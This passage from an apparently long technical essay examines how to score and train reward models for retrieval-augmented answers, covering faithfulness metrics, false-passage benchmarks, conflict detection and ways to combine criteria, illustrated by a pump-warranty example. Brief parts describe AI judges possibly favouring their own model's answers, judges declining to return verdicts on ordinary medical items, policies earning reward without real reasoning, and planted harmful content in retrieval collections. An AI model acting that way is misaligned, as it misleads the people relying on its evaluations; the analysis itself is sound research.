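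The verdict on candidate B depends on this. The passages don't contradict its claim about the seals, because they contain no information about this pump's seals.

| Rule | A (reports the gap) | B (invents seal cover) |
|---|---|---|
| Passages must support each claim, and a reported gap counts as an unsupported claim | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Passages must support each claim, and reported gaps are left out | 1/1 | 1/2 |
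| Passages must not contradict any claim | 2/2 | 2/2 |

Only the middle rule puts A ahead.

DeepEval's documentation is inconsistent about whether a true claim that is missing from the passages counts as unfaithful. According to its FAQ it does, but the default definition doesn't imply this. A stricter option for ambiguous claims is off by default. In another mode, a model called Jev answers three questions about the whole answer, and the question about support has twice the weight of the one about contradiction. Because of these different settings, two teams can both report a "DeepEval faithfulness score" but have measured different things.

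The rule against contradictions fails when there are no passages. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Bal and Puhan (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini 250 biomedical questions with five kinds of retrieval and once with none. DeepEval's faithfulness score was between 0.893 and 0.902 with retrieval and 0.978 without. Bal and Puhan explain the higher score as an artefact, since an answer can't contradict passages that don't exist. The answers without retrieval scored only 0.287 for relevance to the question, against 0.658 to 0.701 with it. Under the RAGAS rule, they should have scored close to zero for faithfulness, because there were no passages to support their claims.

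### Gaps, inferences and omissions

Requiring support avoids that artefact but brings back the problem with reported gaps. A judge with purpose-written rules agreed with the human label on 19 of the 20 hand-labelled responses that RAGAS failed to sort. RAGAS measures whether an answer stays within the passages, so Mohammadi does not consider that failure a defect. The problem arises when a developer uses RAGAS to compare answers that should admit a gap.

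*MTRAG* (2025), a benchmark of RAG conversations, handles refusals before it applies the faithfulness score. A separate judge, with over 97% accuracy, detects whether the answer is a full "I don't know". Such an answer gets 1 if the question is unanswerable from the passages and 0 if it is at least partly answerable. An attempt to answer an unanswerable question also gets 0, and all other answers get the usual score. In the pump example, candidate C correctly gets 0 with both passages and 1 when the first is removed. With both passages present, candidate A still goes through the ordinary faithfulness check, so its honest remark about the seals can halve its score.

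Judges can also fail on claims that must be inferred from the passages. Suppose the customer mentions buying the pump in May 2025, and the answer states that the warranty ends in May 2027. This follows from the 24-month warranty, but no passage contains the date. Es and colleagues define a faithful claim as one that can be inferred from the passages, which should cover simple arithmetic. In Mohammadi's test, though, the RAGAS judge applied the definition too narrowly, rejecting arithmetic on figures from the reference material as well as advice to the user.

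Telling a judge to be more generous is risky because judges already missed many small overstatements in Mohammadi's pilot. When two models were told to stay within the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 found an added or strengthened claim in 2% of the covered parts of one model's answers and 8% of the other's. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them in 17% and 19% of the same parts.

People also find this distinction hard to make. Mohammadi's labels matched the judge's on 28 of 30 parts before the rules had a category for a correct answer with an unsupported addition. After that category was added, they matched on only 18 of 30 parts in a new sample, and five of the twelve disagreements were Mohammadi's mistakes. In a later round, some disagreements were strengthened claims the judge had missed, and an equal number were fair paraphrases Mohammadi had wrongly flagged.

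The score also doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. Santillana tested models on explaining decisions in Formula 1 races, where timing data gives a complete list of the relevant facts. In Portuguese, Grok 4.3 had the highest share of supported claims, 0.89, but it stated only 46% of the relevant facts and came last when the two measures were combined. In the pump example, candidate D, which copies the warranty passage, scores a perfect 1, and an answer that repeated a misprint in the manual would also score 1.

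### Tests with planted contradictions

A judge's accuracy is hard to measure on ordinary answers because someone has to find all the errors first. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, introduced the errors themselves. They started from questions with human-written answers and supporting passages. For each question, a language model chose one claim that determined the answer and rewrote every passage that stated it. For example, it changed a 48% rise in women's basketball attendance to 35%. Automatic checks tested whether the altered passages were consistent and no longer revealed the original claim, and 275 of the 300 questions passed all of them.

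GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash then answered from the altered passages. An answer that faithfully reported 35% was therefore wrong according to the original passages. The same three models judged every answer against those originals, without being told about the changes. Across the nine combinations of writer and judge, F1 scores for catching the planted errors ranged from 79.7% to 87.9%. When a judge flagged an error, it pointed to one of the altered passages at least 94% of the time.

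Judges caught 84.6% of the errors in answers that adopted the altered claim, but only 66.7% in answers that gave both the altered and the original version. They flagged none of the 14 answers that gave only the original version. Most of the apparent false alarms concerned refusals or reports of conflicting evidence. Of 25 apparent false alarms checked by hand, 22 were real errors of another kind, two were labelling mistakes and one was unclear. For example, one answer avoided the planted claim about the US Securities and Exchange Commission but credited the commission with an accounting rule from a different body.

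Selvam and Ghosh also tested whether judges are more lenient toward their own model's answers. Because the three models wrote different answers, some harder to judge than others, Selvam and Ghosh compared verdicts on the same answer between the judge that shared the writer's model and the other two. Judges caught planted errors in their own model's answers 0.5 percentage points less often than the other judges did, with a 95% interval from 2.7 points less to 1.7 points more. The difference varied by model, from 3.8 points less for GPT to 6.0 points more for Gemini. But Gemini caught the most planted errors in all three models' answers, so its figure probably reflects general strictness rather than extra strictness toward its own answers.

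Judges did flag their own model's answers 4.3 points less often than other judges did when those answers had avoided the planted claim. Selvam and Ghosh attribute this to the labels recording only the planted error while the judges looked for any error. That doesn't fully rule out favouritism, because if most of those flags were correct, a judge that raises fewer of them may be missing real errors in its own model's answers. The researchers found no missed errors in 31 cases that judges had passed, but a sample that small can't exclude a miss rate of up to about 10%.

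Mohammadi's pilot is weak evidence in the same direction. When Sonnet replaced Haiku as judge, the share of covered parts with an added claim rose from 25% to 56% in Haiku's own answers and from 26% to 41% in Llama's. Haiku may have judged its own answers too leniently, or its additions may have been harder to spot.

Planted contradictions are also among the easier errors to catch, because a passage states the opposite. No passage contradicts Candidate B's claim about the seals, so a judge has to notice that the supporting passage is about a different pump.

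## When the passages are wrong or contradict each other

An answer can repeat its passages accurately and still be wrong. Suppose the passage about the pump's warranty comes from a 2022 manual, and the manufacturer has since extended the warranty from 24 months to 36 without updating the collection. Leaving the seals aside, faithfulness and correctness now give different verdicts on some answers:

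| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | "The 2022 manual gives 24 months." | "The warranty is 24 months." |
| **Unfaithful** | "The warranty is 36 months." | "The warranty is 12 months." |

Comparing an answer with the passages shows which row it belongs in, but choosing the column requires a fact that the passages don't contain. The top-left answer is correct only because it makes a claim about the manual, and it doesn't give the customer the current figure. Everyone would rank "12 months" last. The disagreement is over how to rank "The warranty is 24 months", which the passages support, against "The warranty is 36 months", which is true.

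### Support, truth or both

Xu and colleagues would prefer the answer "24 months", because they treat the passages as a gold-standard source and require every factual statement in an answer to be attributable to them. They base their case on a 2024 McKinsey survey in which 63% of respondents named inaccurate output as the greatest risk in their organisations' use of generative AI. Relying on the passages is also practical, because the operator chose the sources and can correct them, so one update to the manual fixes every later answer. Anyone who has the passages can check whether they support a claim, while checking whether the claim is true may take outside research.

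In the part of RAG-RewardBench that deals with conflicts, Jin and colleagues prefer answers that give the true facts over answers that repeat misinformation from the passages. They had GPT-4o write the false documents, using questions from three existing datasets. They favor the truth because retrieved text is often misleading or out of date. In May 2024, Google's search engine told users to put glue on pizza. As Pham Van and Tran (2026) point out in *Don't Pick a Winner*, that advice was faithful to a retrieved page, which was a joke in a forum thread.

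Jin and colleagues want reward models to rank an answer lower if it gives away another customer's phone number, even when the answer is true and fully supported by the passages. They also want the models to reject answers that repeat harmful content an attacker has planted in the collection, however faithful those answers are.

A developer can also score correctness separately from faithfulness, as Franzone and colleagues do in their legal work. Separate scores help the developer find what to fix. High faithfulness with low correctness points to a fault in the collection, while low faithfulness with high correctness suggests that the model isn't using the collection. But best-of-N selection and training both need a single ranking. If the two scores are weighted equally, "24 months" and "36 months" tie, so the developer still has to decide whether faithfulness or correctness matters more.

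### Tests with false passages

Researchers study these conflicts by rewriting passages to state something false. Early tests swapped one name for another. According to *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), models in a 2021 study tended to ignore such edits and answer from memory, but later work traced this to how crude the swaps were. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* reports that models readily accept false evidence if it is coherent and convincing. When only some of the evidence agrees with their memory, however, they favour that part.

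*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) pairs school science questions with several paragraphs of invented evidence for a wrong answer, written by a language model. In one item, the passages describe iron-like compounds in wood, and the expected answer to why a branch floats is that wood is magnetic. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly without passages, but with the false passages it gave the answer they supported only 47.5% of the time. Ming and colleagues count the other responses as failures because people who read the passages found the expected answer 95% of the time.

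*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) had scored the same behaviour the opposite way, counting it as an error when a model gave up a correct answer to follow a wrong passage. It used 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and news, and altered the answers in the passages by degrees, from slightly wrong to absurd. When its own answer was right and the passage was wrong, GPT-4o followed the passage 60.8% of the time, and Claude Opus did so 31.3% of the time. A model that ignored every passage would score perfectly on these cases, so the test also includes questions where the passage is right and the model's own answer is wrong. On those, both models followed the passage about 90% of the time.

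GPT-4o therefore looks too sceptical on one benchmark and too trusting on the other. This is partly because Ming and colleagues used claims that contradict common sense, and Wu and colleagues found that models follow a passage less often the further its figure is from the truth. But even a model that behaved identically on both tests would get opposite marks, because the benchmarks define the correct answer differently.

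Newer models still adopt false answers from passages, and how often they do depends heavily on the prompt. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) wrote three passages for each of 3,629 questions about dated events. One supports the true answer, one supports a false answer and one contains no answer. The baseline prompt let models use both the passage and their own knowledge, and told them to give the answer they believed when the two conflicted. Another prompt told them to check the passage's reliability, then answer from it or abstain.

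For events before its training cutoff, GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer 42.7% of the time under the baseline prompt and 74.8% under the prompt that asked for a check. Its accuracy with true passages also fell, from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because it abstained more. The check itself may not have caused these changes. In a separate comparison on 902 recent questions, putting the passage first raised the adoption of false answers, and adding a check lowered it again in all five models tested. A prompt that warned of misleading passages and put the model's own knowledge first recovered 82.5% to 98.9% of the correct answers on older events that were lost under the checking prompt.

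### What a reward model needs to know to prefer the truth

A reward model that prefers true answers should rank "36 months" above "24 months" when the manual is out of date, and below it when the manual is current. The question, passages and answers are the same in both cases, so the ranking has to depend on something else, such as a reference answer, a newer source or the reward model's parametric knowledge. Benchmarks and training sets can include reference answers, but live questions don't have them. The manual's date is a reason to doubt "24 months", but it doesn't show that the correct figure is 36.

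Parametric knowledge also has a cutoff date. For events after GPT-5.1's cutoff, Lai and Huang found that it adopted the false answer about 92% of the time under either prompt. They tested models that write answers, but a reward model would have the same limit, since it can't detect a false report of something its training data didn't cover. It could also mark down a correct new passage because its training data contained the old figure.

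Detecting a conflict doesn't show which side is right either. Pham Van and Tran examined AdaCAD, a method that pushes a model towards the supplied text more strongly the more that text changes its predictions. When the supplied facts were wrong, the average push was 0.375 if the model's own answer was right and 0.367 if it wasn't, a difference within the margin of error. The size of the disagreement therefore didn't indicate which side was right. On questions the model could answer correctly alone, it gave a wrong answer with 69.7% of the wrong texts when using AdaCAD and 19.9% without it.

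A false passage can also keep a model from giving a correct answer that it would give without the passage. On questions that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B could answer correctly unaided, it gave the right answer with only 8.2% of the wrong texts, even though its prompt allowed it to use its own knowledge. When it first wrote notes on which supplied facts it could confirm or contradict, the figure rose to 67.0%. A judge that has to prefer the truth might also benefit from writing such notes, although the smaller Llama-3.1-8B reached only 32.2% with them.

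A model that relies on parametric knowledge will sometimes give a wrong answer from memory even when the passage is correct. Wu and colleagues chose between GPT-4o's answers with and without the passage by comparing its confidence in each. After they adjusted for differences between the two confidence distributions, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but the rate at which the model kept its own wrong answer despite a correct passage also rose, from 2.1% to 8.5%.

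Rewarding truth would also teach the policy this habit. *Parameters vs. Context* (2026) presents a training method that deliberately encourages it by teaching a model to fall back on parametric knowledge when the retrieved evidence is unreliable. But a policy would earn full reward for "36 months" whether it detected that the manual was outdated or ignored the manual entirely. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) treats a correct answer given on insufficient passages as a possible sign of reliance on parametric knowledge, which a reward based only on correctness would not take into account.

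### Reporting the disagreement

Now suppose the retriever also finds the manufacturer's current warranty page, which gives 36 months. The reward model can now detect a problem without outside knowledge. Such conflicts are common. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that retrieval returns contradictory evidence for 25% of open-domain questions, and Pham Van and Tran cite a figure of 57% for web queries.

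Many faithfulness checks miss them. A checker that accepts a claim if any one document supports it, as MiniCheck does, would give full marks to both "24 months" and "36 months". Liu and colleagues instead compare each claim with every document separately and label the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The main score is the share of an answer's claims that are in conflict, so lower is better. A second score measures how lopsided the evidence is for each claim, then averages over the claims:

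$$\frac{|D^-|}{|D^+| + |D^-|}$$

Here D⁺ is the set of supporting documents and D⁻ is the set of contradicting ones. "The warranty is 24 months" has one supporting document and one contradicting document, so it gets 1 on the main score and 1/2 on the second score. "The documents give either 24 or 36 months" gets 0 on both scores, because partial support counts as support and neither document contradicts it.

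With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method correctly labelled 93.5% of 2,293 claims as in conflict or not, but using it as a reward would still be risky. Liu and colleagues suspect that it penalises answers of the form "the manual gives 24 months; the warranty page gives 36", because a judge may split the sentence and treat each half as taking a side. Such an answer is probably the most useful one for the customer. In their test on report writing, detailed instructions to hedge and attribute claims barely lowered GPT-5.4-Mini's share of conflicting claims, from 51.3% to 50.2%, and Qwen3-32B's share rose from 53.9% to 55.8%. A refusal would also score well, because an answer that avoids every disputed claim has no conflicts.

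The method also gives every document equal weight. In one case, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum, not chewing it. After feedback about the conflict, the model switched to a wrong answer because several authoritative-looking documents supported that answer.

Researchers disagree about what an answer should do with a conflict once it has found one:

- *EviBench* (2026), a benchmark of product questions, calls for abstaining and citing the two sources that conflict.
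- *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (2026) asks for one main conclusion, with its sources and any contrary findings. Having more studies on one side is not a sufficient reason to prefer it.
- *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) varies the response with the cause. Differing opinions call for a neutral account that names who holds which view, while misinformation calls for a correction based on more credible documents in the set.

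It seems best to reward different responses to different kinds of conflict, because a single rule would treat an outdated manual like a scientific dispute. Under the *EviBench* rules, different dates or product variants don't by themselves count as an unresolved conflict, so a disagreement between the 2022 manual and the current warranty page needn't lead to a refusal. A good answer would give 36 months, cite the warranty page and perhaps mention that the manual has an older figure.

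A reward for reporting conflicts must also penalise false alarms. FaithEval includes 1,500 items with contradictory documents, for which the right answer is "conflict". *Thomson* (2026) tests a model on these items because lawyers also need to spot contradictions in retrieved material. But when Ming and colleagues added an instruction about conflicts to questions with consistent documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 90% to 85%.

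Disclosure is harder when every passage agrees on the same falsehood. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five models documents that contradicted facts the models had reliably gotten right. They scored whether each response flagged the conflict, corrected the claim and made clear what came from the document. In the multiple-choice tests, only about a third of responses flagged the conflict. In more realistic tasks, models flagged nearly all of the least plausible falsehoods but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open-weight models often noted a conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the answer. Training could plausibly correct this fault.

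Luo and colleagues could score disclosure because they had created the falsehoods. A live reward model has no record of which passages are false, and a strict faithfulness check may even penalise a sensible warning. In "The 2022 manual gives 24 months, but this may have changed", no passage supports the second clause, so the answer could lose half its score in the same way as the remark about missing seal information.

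### Matching the rule to the use

Pham Van and Tran show why no fixed rule suits every system. Let π be the share of passages that are right, among those that offer an answer. If a method scores S₁ with right passages and S₀ with wrong ones, its expected score is

$$S(\pi) = \pi S_1 + (1-\pi)S_0$$

The researchers tested this by keeping each question fixed and changing only the supplied facts. They scored methods by the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With Qwen, methods that followed the supplied facts or weighed them implicitly scored 64 to 72 when the facts were right and −57 to −74 when they were wrong. A method with scores of 70 and −70 would average 56 if 90% of passages were right, but 0 if only half were. Two methods that started from the model's memory avoided such low scores when the facts were wrong, but scored only 40 and 1 when they were right.

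Choosing between the retrieved text and the reward model's own knowledge is fairly easy in a contract archive, because someone who asks for a contract's notice period wants to know what that contract states. The model's knowledge of typical notice periods should not affect the score. The main danger is that the retriever missed an amendment or the answer ignored one, and dates and version numbers help more with that than general knowledge does.

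Open web search is different because nobody has vetted the pages and the user is usually asking about the world rather than about the pages themselves. A reward that accepts any claim supported by a retrieved page would favour an answer that repeats a page's advice to put glue on pizza. For web search, it makes more sense to reward answers that name their sources and disclose doubts, and to train with reference answers where they exist.

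The pump manual falls between these cases because the operator controls the collection but may let it go out of date. Pham Van and Tran's own system takes the share of correct passages as a setting, which an operator could estimate by checking a sample. The system beat the best existing method at every mixture they tried, by up to 26 points. But the gains vanished on questions whose answers the model had not learned, and few models are likely to have learned the current warranty on a particular pump. A reward model instructed to prefer the truth would have no better source than the manual for such a question.

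## Relevance, completeness, conciseness and the order of the criteria

An answer can be useless even when the passages are right and fully support it. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who supplies a company's annual financial report and asks for the main reasons revenue fell in the third quarter. The response is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." This gets full marks for faithfulness because the report supports it, but it doesn't include any of the reasons the user asked for.

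Three further criteria can identify such answers. **Relevance** is how well an answer addresses what the user asked. **Completeness** is how much of the needed information in the passages the answer includes. **Conciseness** is how fully it leaves out everything else.

In the pump example with both passages present, candidate D, the copied warranty passage, is complete because the 24 months is the only needed fact in the passages. But it is only half relevant because it doesn't address the question about seals. If the copied text also explains how to register the pump, D isn't concise either. Others define these criteria differently. In their judge prompt, Xu and colleagues define a response as complete if it addresses all aspects of the question, which would make D incomplete. Es and colleagues define relevance so broadly that both missing and redundant information lower it.

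### Measuring relevance

The relevance score in RAGAS works backwards from the answer. A language model reads the answer and writes questions that it could be answering. The documentation for Ragas' *answer relevance* sets the default at three. A second model turns each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The score is the average similarity between the embedding of the user's question, $e(q)$, and those of the $n$ generated questions:

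$$AR = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos\big(e(q), e(q_i)\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Given candidate D, the model would probably write "How long is the warranty on this pump?", which matches only half of what the customer asked. Candidates A and B would both produce questions about the warranty's length and the seals, so the score can't show that A admits a gap while B invents a promise. Es and colleagues deliberately leave factual support to the faithfulness score.

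To test the method, Es and colleagues reused their 50 Wikipedia questions and paired each ordinary answer with one that ChatGPT had been told to leave incomplete. In 78% of pairs, the score was higher for the answer that human annotators preferred, compared with 95% for faithfulness. Agreement was lower still when ChatGPT was asked to grade the answers from 0 to 10 (52%) or to choose between them directly (40%). Es and colleagues attributed the lower agreement on relevance to the often subtle differences between the answers.

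The larger problem is that relevance scores mean little by themselves. Roychowdhury, Soman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain*, ran RAGAS on 715 questions about telecom standards and inspected the intermediate steps. Some of the generated questions were wrong, and others were trivial rewordings. For answers written from the right passage, average relevance was 0.55 with one embedding model and 0.90 with another. Giving the answering model the wrong passage changed relevance much less. In one setup, it fell only from 0.78 to 0.74, while agreement with the facts in the reference answers fell from 0.77 to 0.24. Whether an answer passes a cut-off such as 0.7 would therefore depend mostly on the embedding model.

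AutoRAG-Research's *Response Relevancy*, which copies the RAGAS logic, sets the score to 0 if the model flags the answer as noncommittal every time it generates a question. A plain refusal is likely to get that flag. With the first pump passage removed, candidate C would then get the lowest possible relevance score despite being the best available answer. A developer who uses this score therefore has to handle refusals separately.

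Alternatively, a judge can read the question and the answer and decide directly whether the answer addresses the question. The system in *ARES* (2023), which has a separate judge for each criterion, was on average 14.4 percentage points more accurate than RAGAS on answer relevance. In *ragR* (2026), a judge disagreed with two human annotators more about unsupported statements and the ranking of retrieved passages than about relevance.

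Judges can also fail to return a verdict. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) asked 25 judges which of two medical passages better answered a query about COVID-19. Claude Sonnet declined 24.7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 declined 5.1%, while the other 23 judges, including Claude Haiku, never declined. Another 22.4% of Sonnet's replies were unreadable, so nearly half of its calls produced no verdict. Declining to judge is different from refusing to answer for lack of evidence. The items were pairs of passages, not RAG answers, but a relevance judge for a medical system could have the same problem. Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that the missing verdicts aren't a random sample, because verdicts on sensitive topics are the most likely to be missing. If a training system recorded each missing verdict as a zero, it would penalise answers for their subject.

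Rewording the instruction also lowered the judges' agreement with themselves, by an average of 3.4 percentage points on the relevance task, beyond the disagreement that came from repeating the same prompt. On a different task, where judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, the drop was 18.1 points. Reducing those ratings to "high" and "low" removed about 59% of that drop. This suggests asking a judge to choose between two options rather than give a grade, although some of the extra stability may not be real, because a two-way choice hides small changes in the judge's assessment.

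### Measuring completeness and conciseness

To measure completeness, someone has to decide what a complete answer contains. For example, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of questions about images in which human annotators list the relevant facts for each question and mark some as essential. A judge then checks whether the response covers the essential facts and, separately, whether it contradicts any listed fact, the image or common knowledge. A response counts as accurate only if it passes both checks.

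Models that do well on one check don't necessarily do well on the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the coverage check on 67.7% of questions and the contradiction check on 58.8%. GPT-5 did worse on coverage, at 59.9%, but better on contradiction, at 64.7%. Their combined accuracy was similar, at 46.9% for Gemini and 44.1% for GPT-5. A reward based on one check alone would have favoured Gemini for coverage or GPT-5 for avoiding contradictions.

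Live questions don't come with a list of essential facts, so a judge has to work out from the passages what belongs in the answer. Comparing two answers can be easier than grading one. Xu and colleagues built test pairs by having a language model remove details from a faithful answer and expand on less important ones, so that both answers were about the same length. Most of the judges they tested were better than RAGAS's embedding score at finding the more complete answer.

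To test conciseness, Xu and colleagues had a model create a worse answer by inserting direct quotations from the passages into a good one without changing its substance. In the question-answering pairs, which also include answers that people had marked as redundant or irrelevant, the worse answer averaged 281 tokens and the better one 116. Always choosing the shorter answer would get many of these pairs right, but it would also put "24 months" ahead of candidate A. Xu and colleagues therefore compare conciseness only between answers that are equally complete.

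### Turning several scores into one verdict

The criteria often conflict. Ros and colleagues tested five models on 200 questions in Khmer, and the one with the highest faithfulness, Qwen3.5-9B, had the lowest relevance. A reward model that has to choose the best answer needs a rule for such cases.

The rule from Xu and colleagues that ranked the four pump answers applies its criteria in a **strict order**: refusal, faithfulness, completeness, then conciseness. Each criterion after the first matters only if two answers tie on all the earlier ones. Relevance is not a separate criterion because their judge prompt includes it in completeness.

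A **weighted sum** multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. *Evaluating Chunking Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Academic Texts* (2026) combines faithfulness and relevance into one "Answer Quality Score" to penalise answers that are relevant but unsupported. The penalty depends on the formula. An answer with relevance 1 and no supported claims gets 0.5 from an equal-weight average but 0 if the two scores are multiplied. The influence of each criterion also depends on how widely its scores vary. Across the five Khmer models, faithfulness ranged from 0.556 to 0.859 and relevance only from 0.779 to 0.867, so equal weights would still give faithfulness more influence on the ranking. A **weighted vote** avoids this problem by giving each criterion's full weight to the winner on that criterion, but it treats a narrow win the same as a wide one.

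A **gate** removes answers that fail a minimum requirement before the main score counts. Jacovi and colleagues use one in FACTS Grounding, a benchmark of 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens. Judges decide whether a response sufficiently addresses the request, and one that doesn't counts as inaccurate however well the document supports it. The remaining responses fail if any claim that needs support lacks it.

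The original gate disqualified a response only if all three judges agreed. This lenient rule made sense because the judges were poor at this task. They were right on 67% to 70% of 450 labelled responses, and the reported error rates imply that always giving the more common label would have scored about 67%. The gate lowered the nine models' average scores by between 0.4 and 2.9 points and swapped the top two models. Cheng and colleagues published the current version in December 2025. It keeps the requests and the gate but uses newer judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. The best model in its first results, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 74.2%.

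This gate would need to change for RAG. In FACTS Grounding, the document always contains what the user asks for, so a response that doesn't answer is always a failure. When a retriever returns insufficient passages, the same gate could disqualify a correct refusal. A RAG system therefore has to check first whether the passages are sufficient, as the strict order does.

### An example where the rules disagree

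Suppose the retriever finds a full warranty sheet for the pump, which says that the warranty lasts 24 months, covers the seals, starts on delivery and requires a receipt. A full answer gives all four facts and adds that claims usually take a week, which no passage supports. Four of its five claims have support, so its faithfulness is 0.8, and it addresses both parts of the question, so its relevance is 1.0. A short answer gives only the 24-month term, so its faithfulness is 1.0 but its relevance is 0.5.

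| Rule | Full answer | Short answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 0.90 | 0.75 | Full |
| Strict order, faithfulness first | 0.8 | 1.0 | Short |
| Relevance of at least 0.6, then faithfulness | 0.8 | Fails the gate | Full |
| Relevance of at least 0.4, then faithfulness | 0.8 | 1.0 | Short |

An equal-weight vote would be a tie, because each answer is better on one criterion. Under the FACTS Grounding rule, the full answer would fail because of its remark about claims.

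With a weighted sum, the ranking of the two answers depends on the weights. If $w$ is the weight on faithfulness and $1-w$ the weight on relevance, the full answer scores $1 - 0.2w$ and the short one $0.5 + 0.5w$. These are equal at $w = 5/7$, so the short answer wins only if faithfulness has more than about 71% of the weight. If the gap in faithfulness were 0.01 instead of 0.2, faithfulness would need more than 98%. The strict order amounts to a sum in which faithfulness has nearly all the weight.

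### For and against the strict order

The main argument for putting faithfulness first is that people who use these systems fear invented content most. Besides the McKinsey survey on inaccuracy, Xu and colleagues cite a Deloitte survey in which 30% named loss of trust through hallucinations as a top concern. In practice, a customer who hears only "24 months" can also see that the question about seals is still open and ask again, whereas one who is told that the seals are covered has no reason to check. The strict order also needs no weights or common scale, so two people can apply it to the same pair and explain why they disagree.

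But these surveys only support ranking inaccuracy first. They don't show that users would give up any amount of useful information to avoid any unsupported remark, and the strict order assumes they would. In the pump example, the strict order withholds the answer about seals because of a comment on processing times. It would also rank "The company faced challenges in Q3" above a detailed list of ten correct reasons with one unsupported figure.

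The image benchmark from Cheng and colleagues contains a real example of this. A model's description of a mural of painted letters covered all four essential facts but failed because it put the artist's signature in white inside the mural, when it is in black below it. The annotators had marked the signature as non-essential, but that label affects only the coverage check, so a contradiction about a minor detail counts as much as one about the main point.

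Near-ties cause a different problem. On the Khmer test, Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.859 for faithfulness and SeaLLMs-v3-7B scored 0.846, a gap that could easily be chance on 200 questions. A strict order that puts faithfulness first would choose Qwen on these averages, although SeaLLMs was well ahead on relevance, 0.867 to 0.779, and agreed better with the facts in the reference answers, 0.352 to 0.303. Single answers have the same problem, because faithfulness is a fraction and two long answers rarely get exactly the same score. An answer with 19 of 20 claims supported beats one with 18 of 19, regardless of which is more complete.

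The strict order can reward padding, because irrelevant but supported claims dilute an error just as repeated ones do. Adding five such claims would raise the full answer's faithfulness from 0.8 to 0.9, so it would rank above the version without them. The conciseness criterion is supposed to penalise padding, but it comes last and wouldn't affect the result.

ContextualJudgeBench avoids most of these difficulties by design. Its faithfulness pairs contain one clearly more faithful answer, and its completeness pairs contain two faithful ones. The benchmark can therefore measure whether a judge follows the order of the criteria in clear cases, but it gives little evidence that the order is right when a small loss of faithfulness brings a large gain in completeness.

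### Allowing for small and minor errors

One remedy is to treat two answers as equally faithful if their scores are within a set tolerance of each other. With a tolerance of 0.05, relevance would decide between the two leading Khmer models. The tolerance should be at least as large as the noise in the scores, which comes partly from how finely a model splits each answer into claims.

However, a tolerance can produce circular preferences. Suppose three answers have faithfulness scores of 0.90, 0.94 and 0.98, and the less faithful ones are more complete. With a tolerance of 0.05, the 0.90 answer beats the 0.94 answer on completeness, as the 0.94 answer does the 0.98 answer, but the 0.98 answer beats the 0.90 answer on faithfulness. A reward model that gives each answer a single number can't reproduce these preferences, and best-of-N selection would have no winner. Sorting faithfulness into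 fixed bands, such as 0.9 to 1.0, prevents the circularity, although two nearly identical scores can then fall on opposite sides of a boundary.

A tolerance also treats every unsupported claim alike. Suppose the warranty sheet does give the processing time for claims but doesn't mention the seals. The full answer still has four supported claims out of five, but the unsupported one is now its promise about the seals. The scores haven't changed, so the average still ranks the full answer higher and the strict order still ranks the short one higher. Yet the short answer seems better when the error is about the seals, while the full answer seems better when it is about processing times, so each rule gets one of the two cases wrong. No tolerance can fix this, because the gap in faithfulness is 0.2 in both cases.

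Weighting claims by severity can distinguish a minor unsupported claim from a serious one. If the two claims that answer the customer's question count three times as much as the other three, the total weight is nine. An unsupported remark about processing times then leaves a faithfulness of 8/9, or 0.89, while an unsupported promise about the seals leaves 6/9, or 0.67. With a tolerance of 0.15, the first gap counts as a tie and the full answer wins on completeness. The second gap is too large, so the short answer wins. Severity weights alone would not correct the equal-weight average, which would still rank the full answer higher in the second case, by 0.83 to 0.75, because its relevance score includes credit for addressing the seals with an invented claim.

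The severity of an unsupported claim is hard to judge. Importance to the question is only a rough guide, because an unsupported aside that the pump can safely run dry could do more damage than a wrong warranty period. Annotators can label the facts for a benchmark in advance, but a live reward model would need a judge to weigh each claim, which adds another source of error. The strict order may be safer where almost any invented statement is harmful, as in legal research, but for a product helpdesk it would reject too many useful answers over harmless errors.

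## Building preference data and training the reward model

A reward model learns to rank answers only from the preference pairs in its training data. If the better answers in those pairs also tend to be longer, or come mostly from one language model, the reward model may learn to favour length or that language model's style instead. Existing question-answering datasets supply questions, passages and reference answers, but few realistic bad answers, so researchers have to produce those and decide what is wrong with each.

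### RAGferee, from search queries to pairs

Coman and colleagues' RAGferee procedure starts from MS MARCO, a dataset of about 800,000 search queries. Each query comes with ten short web passages and labels showing which passages contribute to the answer.

MS MARCO marks 38% of its questions as having no answer in the passages. The researchers threw these out as too easy and made harder ones. They tried to match the web address of each passage to a full document in a separate collection of about 10 million. When a passage that contributed to the answer had no match, they relabelled the question as unanswerable. The remaining passages are often on topic. In the pump example, once the first passage is gone, the passage about the older model still looks as if it might help.

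This relabelling can be wrong, because it marks a question "unanswerable" when any contributing passage is missing, even if a remaining passage is enough to answer it. A pair built from such a question would teach the reward model to prefer a refusal to a good answer. Only a tenth of the final pairs come from unanswerable questions, which limits the effect.

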